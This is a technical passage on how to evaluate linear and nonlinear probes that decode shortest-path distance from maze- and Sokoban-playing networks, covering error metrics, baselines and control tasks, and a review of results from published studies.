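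A linear probe can make an activation that only separates near from far look like a graded measure of distance. Suppose an activation is 1 when the goal is at most five steps away and 0 otherwise, and distances from 1 to 10 are equally common. The best linear probe predicts 3 steps when the activation is 1 and 8 when it is 0. Its average error is only 1.2 steps and its R² is 0.76, yet the activation is the same at one step as at five. Training a logistic probe for each *k* to predict whether the goal is at most *k* steps away would reveal this, since the probe for five steps would be perfect and the others would not.

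*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* deals with this problem by scoring near and far distances separately. It trains one probe on distances with every value below 15 centimetres raised to 15, and another with every value above 15 lowered to 15. It then computes how well the first probe predicts true distances above 15 centimetres and how well the second predicts those below. In the near-or-far example, both scores would be 0, because the activation is constant within each range.

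### Measuring the error

For a probe that predicts a number, the mean absolute error over *M* test positions is

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}|\hat d_m - d_m|.$$

It is in steps, so it is easy to interpret. R² compares the squared errors with those from always guessing the mean distance $\bar d$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (d_m - \hat d_m)^2}{\sum_m (d_m - \bar d)^2}.$$

Suppose the true distances in four positions are 2, 4, 6 and 10, and the probe predicts 3, 4, 5 and 8. The errors are 1, 0, 1 and 2 steps, so the mean absolute error is 1.0. The squared errors add up to 6. The mean true distance is 5.5, and the squared differences between the true distances and this mean add up to 35, so R² is 1 − 6/35, or about 0.83. Always guessing 5.5 would give a mean absolute error of 2.5.

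The predictions in this example are too high for the shortest route and too low for the longest. Penalised probes often show this pattern, because smaller weights pull predictions towards the mean. A single average error hides this pattern, so it helps to report the error separately for each distance. R² can be negative on new positions, which means the probe did worse than always predicting the mean.

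On skewed data, a probe should at least have a lower mean absolute error than always guessing the median, which can be a better constant guess than the mean. If the distances are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11, always guessing the mean of 3 gives an error of 3.2, while always guessing the median of 1 gives 2.0.

Accuracy can be misleading for yes-or-no facts when one answer is rare. Suppose the goal is within five steps in 10 of 100 positions. A probe that always answers "no" is 90 percent accurate. Another probe answers "yes" 12 times and is right 8 times. Its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, is 8/12. Its recall, the share of true cases that it finds, is 8/10. The F1 score combines the two:

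$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} \approx 0.73.$$

A probe that always answers "no" finds none of the true cases, so its F1 is 0. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 above 0 that depends on how common the true cases are. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for whether the Sokoban agent was moving in a cycle had an F1 of 31.0 percent, compared with 12.8 percent for always answering "yes". With more than two classes, macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Bush and colleagues used macro F1 because on most squares of a Sokoban board, no box will ever be pushed.

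Unlike F1, the area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the probability at which an answer counts as "yes". It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives two near positions scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three far positions scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The near position has the higher score in five of the six near-far pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Because AUC measures only the ranking, a probe that gives every near position 0.02 and every far one 0.01 has a perfect AUC, although its probabilities are useless for computing an expected distance.

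Another option is to balance the data. McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false cases and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. This put their logistic results on the same range as R², but a score of 0.75 doesn't mean the same thing on both scales.

### Global, pooled and local probes

Which activations a probe reads can matter as much as its formula. A global probe can combine information from across the board, for example by counting the arrows in a stored route.

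A global linear probe can have a large error even when a layer contains the exact distance, because its weights belong to fixed squares. Suppose a layer holds, at each open square, the correct distance from that square to the goal. The agent's distance is then the number at the agent's square, but that square changes from position to position. To pick out the right number, the probe would have to multiply the number at each square by a marker for whether the agent is there, and a weighted sum cannot multiply two activations.

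*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* encounters this limit when it probes for a map of the walls. The probe has to combine the network's activations with the agent's position, and a linear probe performs poorly. Accuracy improves with each added layer up to four, so the study uses a four-layer probe.

The same limit weakens Arghal and colleagues' conclusion about how their language model encodes its map of the grid. Their probe takes the activations and one cell's coordinates, and predicts what is in that cell. On 11×11 grids, a nonlinear probe was 75.7 percent accurate and a linear one 39.1 percent, which they take as a sign that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. But a linear probe with these inputs adds one term for the coordinates, which is the same in every maze, to another for the activations, so a new maze changes its scores by the same amount for every cell. It could not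 read out a detailed map even if the map were stored linearly. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) does this for walls, with one probe for each layer, square and direction. Each probe reads the activations at the same token, which marks the start of the path.

A researcher can apply a local probe to any square, including the agent's own. The same weights can also be used on every square to predict its distance to the goal, which gives many examples per maze. Bush and colleagues' local probes predicted one of five classes from 32 activations, so they had 160 weights, or 1,440 when they also read the eight surrounding squares. The larger probes were only slightly better on the agent's activations but much better on the raw board, which suggests the agent stores its plan for a square at the square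 itself.

A probe that reads a single square misses anything stored on other squares, even adjacent ones. Taufeeque and colleagues found that some features for targets and boxes were active one square away from the object. A 3×3 probe can catch such a shift.

A pooled probe takes the average or maximum of each channel over the whole board. This reduces AlphaZero's 16,384 activations to 256, which makes overfitting less likely and lets the same probe work on boards of different sizes. Pooling discards locations, so the probe cannot pick out the agent's square, but the average does preserve counts. If one channel marks the squares on the agent's route, a six-step route on the 5×5 grid gives an average of 6/25 = 0.24, and a ten-step route gives 0.40. If the channel also marks rejected routes, their squares are added to the count.

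Taufeeque and colleagues compared the three approaches on the Sokoban agent's value output, which falls with every step the agent still has to take, though it is not itself a distance. Depending on the layer, the R² was 97.7 to 99.7 percent for global probes, 95.2 to 99.5 percent for probes on averaged activations, and 41.0 to 79.2 percent for local probes. They think the first two kinds of probe probably count the squares that the agent is going to step on. The results fit that explanation, because averaging preserves the count, while no single square contains it. The results don't show whether the network computes the count or only the probe does.

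### Comparing layers and checkpoints

A single probe error is hard to interpret, so researchers compare errors across layers and checkpoints, and against controls such as the raw input and an untrained network. McGrath and colleagues argue that if the fitting procedure is identical, any difference in accuracy must come from the activations. This holds only if several things stay the same.

The choice of test positions matters most, because the games an agent plays change as it improves. Suppose a probe is always wrong by exactly 2 steps. If distances from 1 to 50 are equally common, its R² is 0.98. If a better agent's games contain only distances from 1 to 10, also equally common, the R² falls to 0.52, although the errors are the same size. McGrath and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same set of human games for every checkpoint instead of positions from AlphaZero's own play.

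Layers are compared fairly when λ is chosen for each one from the same list of values, using the same validation positions. A single λ for all layers can constrain some probes less than others. If a later layer represents the distance in the same way but with activations twice as large, the probe needs weights only half as large. Its L1 penalty is then half as large and its L2 penalty a quarter, so the same λ constrains it less. Rescaling the activations removes this difference, but the best λ may still vary because one layer may store the distance in a few activations and another may spread it over hundreds. A result that changes when L2 replaces L1 may therefore reflect how widely a layer spreads the distance rather than how much a linear readout can recover.

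Probes on wider layers need more data. AlphaZero's input has 7,616 numbers, fewer than half as many as each of its layers. With few positions, a probe on a layer may overfit more than a probe on the input, which could hide a real improvement from input to layer. With more positions, the probe on the layer could become the more accurate of the two. Fitting the probes to 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 positions would show whether the ranking of the layers changes with sample size.

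Small differences between layers may still be due to chance. Bush and colleagues fitted each probe from five random starting points, which shows how much the result depends on the fitting process, but not how much it depends on which levels are in the test set. To estimate the test set's effect, a researcher can recompute the difference between two layers on many random resamples of the test mazes. Each resample should draw whole mazes rather than individual positions, because positions from the same maze share its walls and their errors tend to be correlated.

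## When does a low probe error say something about the network?

A probe can predict shortest-path distance well from a network that has learned nothing about it. This can happen for several reasons, each with its own control. The distance may already be easy to read from the input, or from a layer with random weights. A powerful probe may compute the distance itself. The probe may also be reading some other quantity that tends to rise with distance, such as the size of the board.

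### The raw input

The simplest control is to fit the same kind of probe to the input. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) did this for language models playing games with hidden information. In one game, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent whose strategy it had to infer. Linear probes on the model's activations predicted the opponent's strategy, the opponent's type and the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. A linear predictor that used only the information in the prompt did almost as well as the probes at predicting the strategy, which is roughly how often the opponent had chosen each action. It stayed near chance for the type and the equilibrium, which are nonlinear functions of that information. The model's layers had therefore made these two quantities easier to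 read with a linear probe.

A linear probe on the raw input is a weak baseline for distance. Suppose the agent and the goal each stand on a random square of an empty 5×5 board, and the input has one grid for each. The probe can only add a number for the agent's square to a number for the goal's square, and the best such sum has an R² of 0.16. Four rectified units can compute the Manhattan distance, which is the shortest path length on an empty board, so a probe on a layer with these units would have an R² of 1. On boards with a few walls, the improvement over the raw input would be nearly as large even if the layer ignored the walls. A second baseline should therefore give the probe the Manhattan distance along with the raw board.

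### Random layers

Probing an untrained copy of the network measures how much of a score random weights alone can provide. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used this baseline when they probed ELMo, a language model, for the part of speech of each word. Linear probes were 97.2 percent accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 percent on its second. On an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors, accuracy was 96.3 percent, so training the layers had added less than one percentage point.

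A small gap between probes on trained and untrained networks can widen when the probes have less data. Hewitt and Liang report that Zhang and Bowman also found almost equal accuracy for trained and untrained networks, but that the trained ones did clearly better when the probes had fewer examples. The same could happen with distance. If the two probes do equally well with 100,000 mazes, but the probe on the trained network does better with 3,000, training has made the distance easier to read.

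The untrained network used as a baseline needs the same architecture as the trained one, and testing several random initializations shows how much its probe error varies. Random layers can lose information with depth, so the last untrained layer can be a weak baseline. Comparing against the best untrained layer is stricter.

### Work done by the probe

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. They call this a control task. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo's first layer, the results in percent were:

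| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Its extra accuracy could easily come from memorising words. Using fewer hidden units, fewer training examples or a penalty on the weights made nonlinear probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to limit probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

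In a control task for distance, the random labels have to depend on something that recurs across boards, such as the agent's square and the goal's square together. If every board had its own random distance, the control would be useless, because the test boards are new and nothing the probe memorised would carry over. A 5×5 board has 600 pairs of agent and goal squares. The control would give each pair a random distance, drawn from the real distances, and keep it the same when the walls change. A probe with a low error on these labels can memorise a table of pairs.

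*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a simpler control for numerical targets. It shuffles the labels among the examples, fits the probe again, and averages the error over ten repetitions. The "probe error reduction" is then 1 minus the ratio of the real error to this control error. A probe with an error of 1 step on the real distances and 2.5 on the shuffled ones scores 0.6. This score can be too high for an overfitted probe. When such a probe is fitted to shuffled labels, its predictions on new positions are noisy and can be worse than a constant guess. This raises the control error and therefore the score. The error from always guessing the median is a safer baseline.

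Some researchers question selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe was 74.48 percent accurate on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the representation holds nothing that helps with random labels. Hewitt and Liang's own results cast doubt on this assumption. With the same linear probe, accuracy on random tags was 75.7 percent on the untrained network, 71.2 on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 on its second. Accuracy on random tags therefore also depends on how easily a probe can recognise individual words from the layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research,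 takes low selectivity to mean that the result is unclear, not that the information is absent.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring both how well a probe predicts and how much effort it needs. A sender transmits the true distances to a receiver who already has the activations. Both fit the same probe to the distances sent so far and use it to predict the next ones. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains, the code length for each distance is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave it. An ordered logistic probe can supply these probabilities.

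Suppose eight distances are equally common, so that a label costs 3 bits without a probe. Two layers might give these costs:

| Labels sent | Bits per label, layer A | Bits per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 101–200 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 201–400 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 401–800 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total bits | 720 | 1,050 |

Both probes end up equally good, but layer B's needs more examples, and its total description length is 330 bits higher. Without any probe, the total would be 2,400 bits. *EigenNoise* (2022) uses this measure because random baselines sometimes do as well as trained representations under ordinary probing, and because the measure depends less on the probe's settings and random starting point. Description length still doesn't show what the probe is reading, since a layer that holds only the Manhattan distance would have a short code on mostly open boards.

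### One maze, and a table of distances

The danger of memorising is greatest when the maze never changes. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* is mainly about control. It studies agents that learn from recorded movements to reach whatever goal they receive as input, and asks whether a more accurate description of the goal would help. In its large maze, where the agent is a simulated four-legged robot, a multilayer probe had near-perfect scores whether it was given the goal's coordinates, a random projection of them or a learned representation. Another type of probe scored higher on a random projection to 256 numbers than on the raw coordinates, although a projection cannot add information.

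The paper argues that in a fixed maze, a probe can achieve a low error just by identifying the goal's square. A flexible probe can learn the maze's table of distances from its training examples and look up the distance.

The alternative in the paper fits nothing. It describes a goal $g$ by a list of numbers $\varphi_i(g)$, which should be the distances from a set of landmark squares $a_i$ to the goal. The estimated distance from the agent's square $s$ is

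$$\hat d(s,g) = \min_i\left[d(a_i,s) + \varphi_i(g)\right].$$

Each sum is the length of a route through one landmark, so it is never shorter than the true distance, and it is exact if the landmark lies on a shortest path. On the 5×5 grid with its gap in row 3, a landmark in the gap gives 3 + 3 = 6, the true distance, while a landmark in the top right corner gives 8 + 6 = 14. When every square was a landmark, the method recovered the true distances up to rounding error. In the paper, a representation's score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true distances, computed over all pairs and separately for near and far pairs.

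This method distinguishes representations that the multilayer probe could not reliably tell apart. A table of random numbers with one row per square identifies every goal, but its rank correlation with the true distances was 0.004. Adding strong noise to the distances of far goals reduced the correlation to −0.41 for far pairs but left it at 0.997 for near pairs.

The method has its own weakness, because the researcher supplies the distances $d(a_i,s)$. Suppose a representation holds 0 for the goal's square and 1,000 for every other landmark. It marks the goal's location and contains no other distances, yet the formula gives the exact answer, which comes from the researcher's table. The researcher also needs to know which number belongs to which landmark, so a network that stores distance in an unknown combination of activations still requires a fitted probe.

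*Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) compares distances between places in a learned representation with their distances in the maze, without using a fitted probe or the table. At the representation's shortest time horizon, the rank correlation was 0.95 for pairs at most eight steps apart and −0.01 for pairs farther apart. At a horizon of 256, it was 0.58 for near pairs and 0.97 for far ones. Averaging over all pairs could hide this difference. The comparison works only if the network represents distance in the maze as distance between activations, which a game-playing network need not do.

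The control results in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* are another reason for caution. In the large maze, with one of the paper's two learning algorithms, agents reached the goal in 30.0 percent of attempts when they received exact distances, 32.2 percent with the learned representation and 31.9 percent with the random table. The agents seem to have used the goal's description for little more than identifying the goal. Adding a random code for the agent's own square raised success to about 71 percent, more than adding exact distances there did.

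Agents can still benefit from exact distances. When the networks received the goal through an attention mechanism, success rose to 63.2 percent with exact distances but only to 36.1 percent with the learned ones. Even then, the agents attended mostly to landmarks near the goal, which is not what the minimum formula requires.

### A new maze for every position

The fixed-maze argument is much weaker when the walls change. On the 5×5 grid, the same agent and goal squares can be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 steps apart, depending on the gap. A probe given only those two squares can do no better than predict 6 every time, which gives an average error of 2.4 steps. A lookup table of whole boards isn't practical either, because even with the agent and goal fixed, the other 23 squares allow about 8.4 million arrangements of walls.

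The argument still holds in a weaker form for new mazes, because a layer that preserves the entire board determines the distance, and a sufficiently powerful probe could compute that distance with the shortest-path recursion. A linear probe cannot do this from the raw board, so limiting the probe's power matters more here than whether the layer contains the information.

Arghal and colleagues come closest to such a test. They trained probes to predict shortest-path length from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, the language model they had tested on grids of different sizes and wall densities. The linear probe's R² was 0.42 before the model reasoned in text about its next move and 0.47 afterwards, with average errors of 3.4 and 3.1 steps. A nonlinear probe had a lower average error after reasoning, 2.7 steps. They take this as a sign that reasoning makes the model's representation of distance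 more accurate. But the same probe's R² fell from 0.40 to 0.36, so its large errors must have become worse relative to the spread of distances.

Arghal and colleagues report no baseline for these scores, which matters because board size alone could account for part of them. Two random squares are on average 4.6 steps apart on an empty 7×7 board and about 10 steps apart on an empty 15×15 board. If the boards were empty and the five sizes from 7×7 to 15×15 were equally common, guessing the average distance for each size would give an R² of 0.20. Knowing roughly where the agent and the goal are would raise the R² further. Their other probes could recover these rough positions but not the detailed layout of the walls. A probe may therefore be able to reach an R² of 0.47 even if the network doesn't represent routes around walls.

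### Quantities that vary with distance

Researchers can deal with a correlated quantity by holding it fixed or by testing the probe on positions where it would predict the wrong distance. Board size is easy to hold fixed by scoring the probe separately on each size. For Manhattan distance, they can compare positions that share the same value, or instead have the probe predict the detour, which is the length of the shortest path minus the Manhattan distance. In the 5×5 example, the detour is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 steps, and a layer that holds only Manhattan distance gives the probe no information about which. But detours tend to be longer on boards with more walls, so the number of walls needs its own baseline.

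Move number also needs a control when the positions come from whole games, because distances tend to shrink as play goes on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models. It uses a probe to predict whether a state from a chain of reasoning leads to the right answer when transplanted into another run. Early states do so more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting a state's place in the chain.

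The paper uses two controls. One gives all states at the same place a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the place. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same place, so the place still helps predict the label but nothing else in the state does. The paper's probes had a higher AUC than the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. A similar control for distance would shuffle the true distances among positions with the same move number. If the probe does no better on the real distances than on the shuffled ones, it may be predicting distance from the move number.

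### Distances that a linear probe misses

A linear probe can also fail even when the activations encode the distance. Suppose the distances from 1 to 10 are represented by equally spaced points around a circle, with two activations as the coordinates. These activations determine the distance exactly, but the best linear probe has an R² of only 0.63.

Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, produced a similar failure with chess positions. They trained a network to compress a position from 768 numbers to 32 and then rebuild it, which it did with 99.7 percent accuracy. During training, they probed the 32 numbers and the rebuilt position for whether White has a queen and whether it is on its starting square. The linear probe's accuracy on the compressed layer levelled off and then fell, even as these facts became steadily clearer in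 the rebuilt position. All information in the rebuilt position must have passed through the compressed layer, so the fall did not mean that the layer had lost the information. A probe with two small hidden layers followed the true trend. The experiment is artificial, as they acknowledge, but a small game-playing network may also have to compress what it stores.

A stronger probe can reach a low error by computing distance itself. On an open board, a nonlinear probe could predict distance from a layer that has already computed it and stores it around a circle, but also from a layer that stores only the agent's and the goal's coordinates. Sobotka and colleagues keep their probes linear so that they can analyse what the model has inferred without adding inference of their own. Hewitt and Liang found errors that such added inference may have caused. Their nonlinear probe often tagged singular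 names ending in "s" as plural, and they suspect that it combined signs of plurals and of proper nouns that the linear probe could not combine so easily. However, nonlinear probes were the most accurate on the harder task of finding which word another depends on, so some of the information may be out of reach for simple probes.

Varying the probe's size can help show whether the network or the probe is computing the answer, but the result can be ambiguous. Arghal and colleagues decoded the language model's planned moves. After the model had reasoned, decoders with one and two layers predicted its next move with 50.6 and 66.5 percent accuracy, and a four-layer decoder did no better than the two-layer one. They argue that larger decoders should consistently do better if the decoders are solving the maze themselves. But accuracy did rise from one layer to two, and with only 3,000 training trajectories,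 the four-layer decoder may have overfit. A more direct check is to fit every size of probe to the raw board and the untrained network too. If the trained network's advantage disappears as the probes get stronger, the probes can compute the distance without its help.

### Accuracy and importance

Pálsson and Björnsson also tested whether the facts that probes decode best are those that matter most for play. They trained versions of the evaluation network in Stockfish, a leading chess program, each without the positions that had one of six features. Each version then played 9,000 games against the normal one. Leaving out positions where only one side has a queen lowered playing strength by 31.6 Elo points. The drop was 21.7 points for positions where only one side has a pair of bishops, and 10.0 for those where only one side has a pair of knights. For positions with exactly five pawns on dark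 squares, a feature chosen to be irrelevant, the drop was 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

These losses had a correlation of 0.69 with probe accuracy on the normal network for linear probes, and 0.73 for neural-network probes. Accuracy was nearly the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although the loss was twice as large for the bishop pair. The losses correlated more strongly with how far probe accuracy fell when the feature was missing from training, at 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for neural-network probes. These correlations come from only six features, none of them a distance. With so few features, a correlation of 0.69 is compatible with true values from about −0.3 to 0.96, and the difference between the two kinds of probe means little.

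Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network did not improve the correlation, and Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that this baseline was unhelpful. Although it did not help rank features by importance, it can still establish whether training made a feature easier to decode. Rodrigues and Kang found an even wider gap between what could be decoded from their puzzle-solving network and what the network used. Removing the directions that linear probes had found did no more damage than removing random ones.

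One could adapt the missing-feature method to distance by training a second network only on boards where walls never lengthen the route. If probes for the detour did equally well on both networks, the normal network's training on detours would not explain the probes' success.

### A test with a moving gap

A test on the 5×5 grid can distinguish between most of these explanations. The network should have learned to solve many different mazes, and it should also solve the test boards. The researcher fits the probe to random 5×5 mazes with distances up to at least 10, excluding all the test boards and their mirror images, then keeps the probe's weights fixed for the test.

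In each test board the agent is at column 1, row 1, the goal is at column 3, row 1, and column 2 is a wall with one or two gaps. The network sees each board as the first position of a new game, so the move number is always the same. Different explanations of a good probe score lead to different predictions:

| What the probe reads | Gap in row 1 | Row 3 | Row 5 | Rows 1 and 3 | Rows 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
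| Shortest path | 2 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Manhattan distance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Distances from a fixed maze with its gap in row 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Weighted sum of open squares | 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 12 |

The boards with two gaps are essential because the weighted sum in the last row, with weights of 2 to 10 from the first example of this grid, gives the exact distance whenever there is only one gap. When a shortcut opens in row 1, the true distance falls but the weighted sum rises, and no other choice of weights gives the correct distance on all five boards.

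Testing the probe on a few more boards would show whether it is just reacting to changes in the walls. With the gap in row 3, an extra wall in the top right corner leaves the distance at 6, so the prediction should barely change. Rotating and mirroring all the boards, and moving the wall to other columns, would provide enough cases to estimate an average error.

The researcher then repeats the procedure on the raw board with Manhattan distance added, on several untrained copies of the network, and with random distances for each pair of agent and goal squares. A trained layer passes if its linear probe follows the gap, gets the two-gap boards right, and has clearly lower error than the same probe on any untrained layer. If only a nonlinear probe passes, it must also have lower error than an equally powerful probe on the raw board, which could itself learn to find the gap.

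## What has been decoded from networks that solve mazes and Sokoban?

The closest thing to a distance that researchers have decoded from a Sokoban network is its value, an estimate of future reward that should fall as the remaining solution gets longer. In mazes, researchers have decoded which squares lie on the shortest route and compared the true distance between two places with the distance between the network's internal representations of them. Among these studies, only Arghal and colleagues' work on a language model gives probe scores for shortest-path length in varied mazes.

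### The value of a Sokoban position

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded the agent's activations while it played hard levels on 10×10 boards. Each layer holds 64 numbers per square, 32 that it outputs and 32 that it keeps as memory. A global probe therefore reads 6,400 numbers, and a probe on activations averaged across squares reads 64. The label was the value the network output, not the reward the agent later collected.

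In the earlier comparison of probe types, R² was above 0.95 for the global and averaged probes but at most 0.79 for local ones. The global score for the last layer is less impressive than it looks, because the network computes its value from that layer's output using a single hidden layer of 256 rectified units. The probe only has to approximate that small network from the same inputs.

The global scores may also be a little too high. The validation set was 20 percent of the time steps from the hard levels, so neighbouring steps from one level may have been in both the fitting and the validation data. But a probe with 64 inputs did nearly as well as one with 6,400, even though it has much less capacity to memorise levels.

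Other probes give some evidence that the global and averaged probes count the squares the agent will step on. A linear probe can predict from the activations at a square whether the agent will visit it and in which direction it will leave, with an F1 of 72.3 percent. Counting the visited squares would give a rough length for the planned route.

The count would differ from the number of steps, though. An agent that walks three squares down a corridor to push a box and then walks back takes six steps but covers each square twice. The plan is also incomplete early in a level. The number of squares with a predicted box push grew by 1.37 per step in ordinary play and by 2.03 when the agent walked in circles. The true distance to the solution does not grow while the agent makes good moves. Taufeeque and colleagues write that the count "almost fully determines the value", but they do not report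 a correlation between the two.

The network may do part of the counting itself. At each update, it takes the average and maximum of every channel over the whole board and feeds a weighted combination back to all the squares. Every square therefore receives some information about the whole board, which may be why a probe on one square can reach an R² of 0.79. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for evidence of another explanation, that the local probes read the values of different candidate plans, but found no such pattern.

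These scores have no baseline from the raw board or an untrained agent. Averaging the raw board would already give the number of boxes not on targets, which helps predict the remaining reward.

### Separating value from distance

Suppose an agent receives a reward *R* for reaching the goal and pays *c* for every step. If it is *d* steps away and takes the shortest route, its value is

$$V = R - c\,d.$$

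When *R* and *c* are the same in every position, *d* equals (*R* − *V*)/*c*. Rescaling the weights of any linear probe for value then turns it into a linear probe for distance with the same R², so no probe score can distinguish the two.

If the agent pays nothing per step but future rewards shrink by a factor γ with each step, the value is

$$V = R\,\gamma^{d}.$$

A linear probe that reads only γ^*d* can approximate the distance *d* but cannot recover it exactly. When γ = 0.97 and distances from 1 to 60 are equally common, its R² for distance is 0.95.

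The Sokoban agent's rewards combine both effects. It pays 0.1 per step, gets 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and γ is 0.97. If one box is left and the agent is certain to finish in *d* steps, the value is

$$V = 11\,\gamma^{d-1} - 0.1\,\frac{1-\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma} \approx 14.67 \times 0.97^{d} - 3.33.$$

| Steps left | Value | Loss of value from one more step |
|---|---|---|
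| 1 | 10.90 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 7.49 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 2.55 | 0.18 |
| 60 | −0.97 | 0.07 |
| 100 | −2.64 | 0.02 |

A small error in value can thus be a large error in distance when the solution is long. If the values in the test positions have a standard deviation of 4, an R² of 0.977, the lowest among the global probes, leaves a typical error of 0.6 in value. That error corresponds to about 2 steps when 10 remain and about 9 steps when 60 remain.

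Value also depends on things other than distance, such as when the agent places the boxes. With four boxes and 40 steps left, an agent that places a box every 10 steps has a value about 0.76 higher than one that places all four in the last four steps. This is roughly the same as the difference made by six steps of distance.

The chance of success matters even more. An agent that is 10 steps from finishing but has only a 50% chance of doing so has a value of about 2.1, the same as an agent that is certain to finish in 33 steps. This is a serious problem for the probe results because the hard levels are ones that earlier networks had failed to solve, so the value probes could partly be detecting whether the agent will succeed.

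A good value estimate also has to reflect the steps the agent will actually take rather than the shortest solution. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which gives the network more time to plan. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels. Each cycle lengthens the agent's route without changing the shortest solution.

The most direct way to separate distance from value is to vary the reward. Suppose the 5×5 grid has goals of different colours, each worth a different amount, and the reward shrinks by 10 percent per step. A goal worth 1 point at distance 2 and a goal worth 1.52 points at distance 6 then both have a value of about 0.81. A probe that reads distance would predict 2 and 6, but one that reads value would predict the same distance for both. The probe should be fitted on boards where all goals are worth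 the same, then tested on the mixed boards. The agent would need training on the mixed boards to learn what the colours mean.

Researchers could run a weaker test on the existing Sokoban agent without retraining it. They could fit a flexible curve that predicts the remaining distance from the value output alone, then check whether adding the activations reduces the error on new levels. If it doesn't, the test gives no evidence that the network represents distance separately from value. If it does, the extra information could still come from a stored route, so researchers would also need local probes at the agent's square.

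The labels for this test can be derived from the shortest solutions that Taufeeque and colleagues published. They computed these with a search algorithm, which took between a few seconds and 15 minutes per level. After *i* moves of an *n*-move solution, *n* − *i* moves remain, so the distance is known at every position along it. None of their own probes used the remaining distance as a target.

### Routes and nearness in a maze network

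Rodrigues and Kang included distance among their targets. They studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with 27 million parameters that receives a whole 30×30 maze and marks a route on it rather than producing one move at a time. It was trained on mazes with the correct route already drawn.

The network keeps two internal states, each with 512 numbers per square. It updates the low-level state more often than the high-level one, and it produces its answer from the high-level state. It can revise its answer up to 16 times, numbered here as steps 0 to 15. Rodrigues and Kang used 1,000 mazes that the network had not been trained on, 800 for fitting the probes and 200 for testing them. Local probes read one square each, with 128 squares sampled per maze. Averaged over five fits, the accuracies of the linear probes in percent were:

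| Target | High-level, step 0 | High-level, step 15 | Low-level, step 0 | Low-level, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square is on the shortest route | 98.2 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 98.9 |
| Square is at most 5 steps from the goal | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.2 |
| Drawn route connects start and goal | 78.6 | 94.5 | 61.2 | 92.3 |
| Drawn route is valid | 84.6 | 95.7 | 68.3 | 92.1 |
| Drawn route is valid and as short as possible | 83.9 | 86.6 | 72.5 | 84.9 |

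The first row's result is almost guaranteed for the high-level state at step 15. The network learned in training to mark the squares on the route, and it does so from this state, so the probe largely repeats the network's own output. The presence of the route in the low-level state is more informative.

Counting the squares that the probe places on the route would give an estimate of its length, but an accuracy of 98.8 percent still leaves about 11 wrong squares in a maze of 900. The length would be wrong by about 11 steps if the errors were all of one kind, and by less if the probe missed some squares and wrongly included others.

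The target in the second row is a true shortest-path quantity, but the 98 percent accuracy means little by itself because few squares are that close to the goal. An open board has at most 61 such squares, and walls reduce the number. If 18 of the 900 squares were close enough and squares were sampled evenly, always answering "no" would also be 98 percent accurate.

When Rodrigues and Kang refitted the probes to compare their weights, accuracy for nearness to the goal was only 84.9 percent on the high-level state and 89.8 percent on the low-level one. Using equal numbers of near and far squares could explain the drop. Guessing would then score 50 percent, and the lower scores would be much stronger evidence than the 98 percent. Even so, the probe could be reading Manhattan distance, which often matches the shortest-path distance over so few steps.

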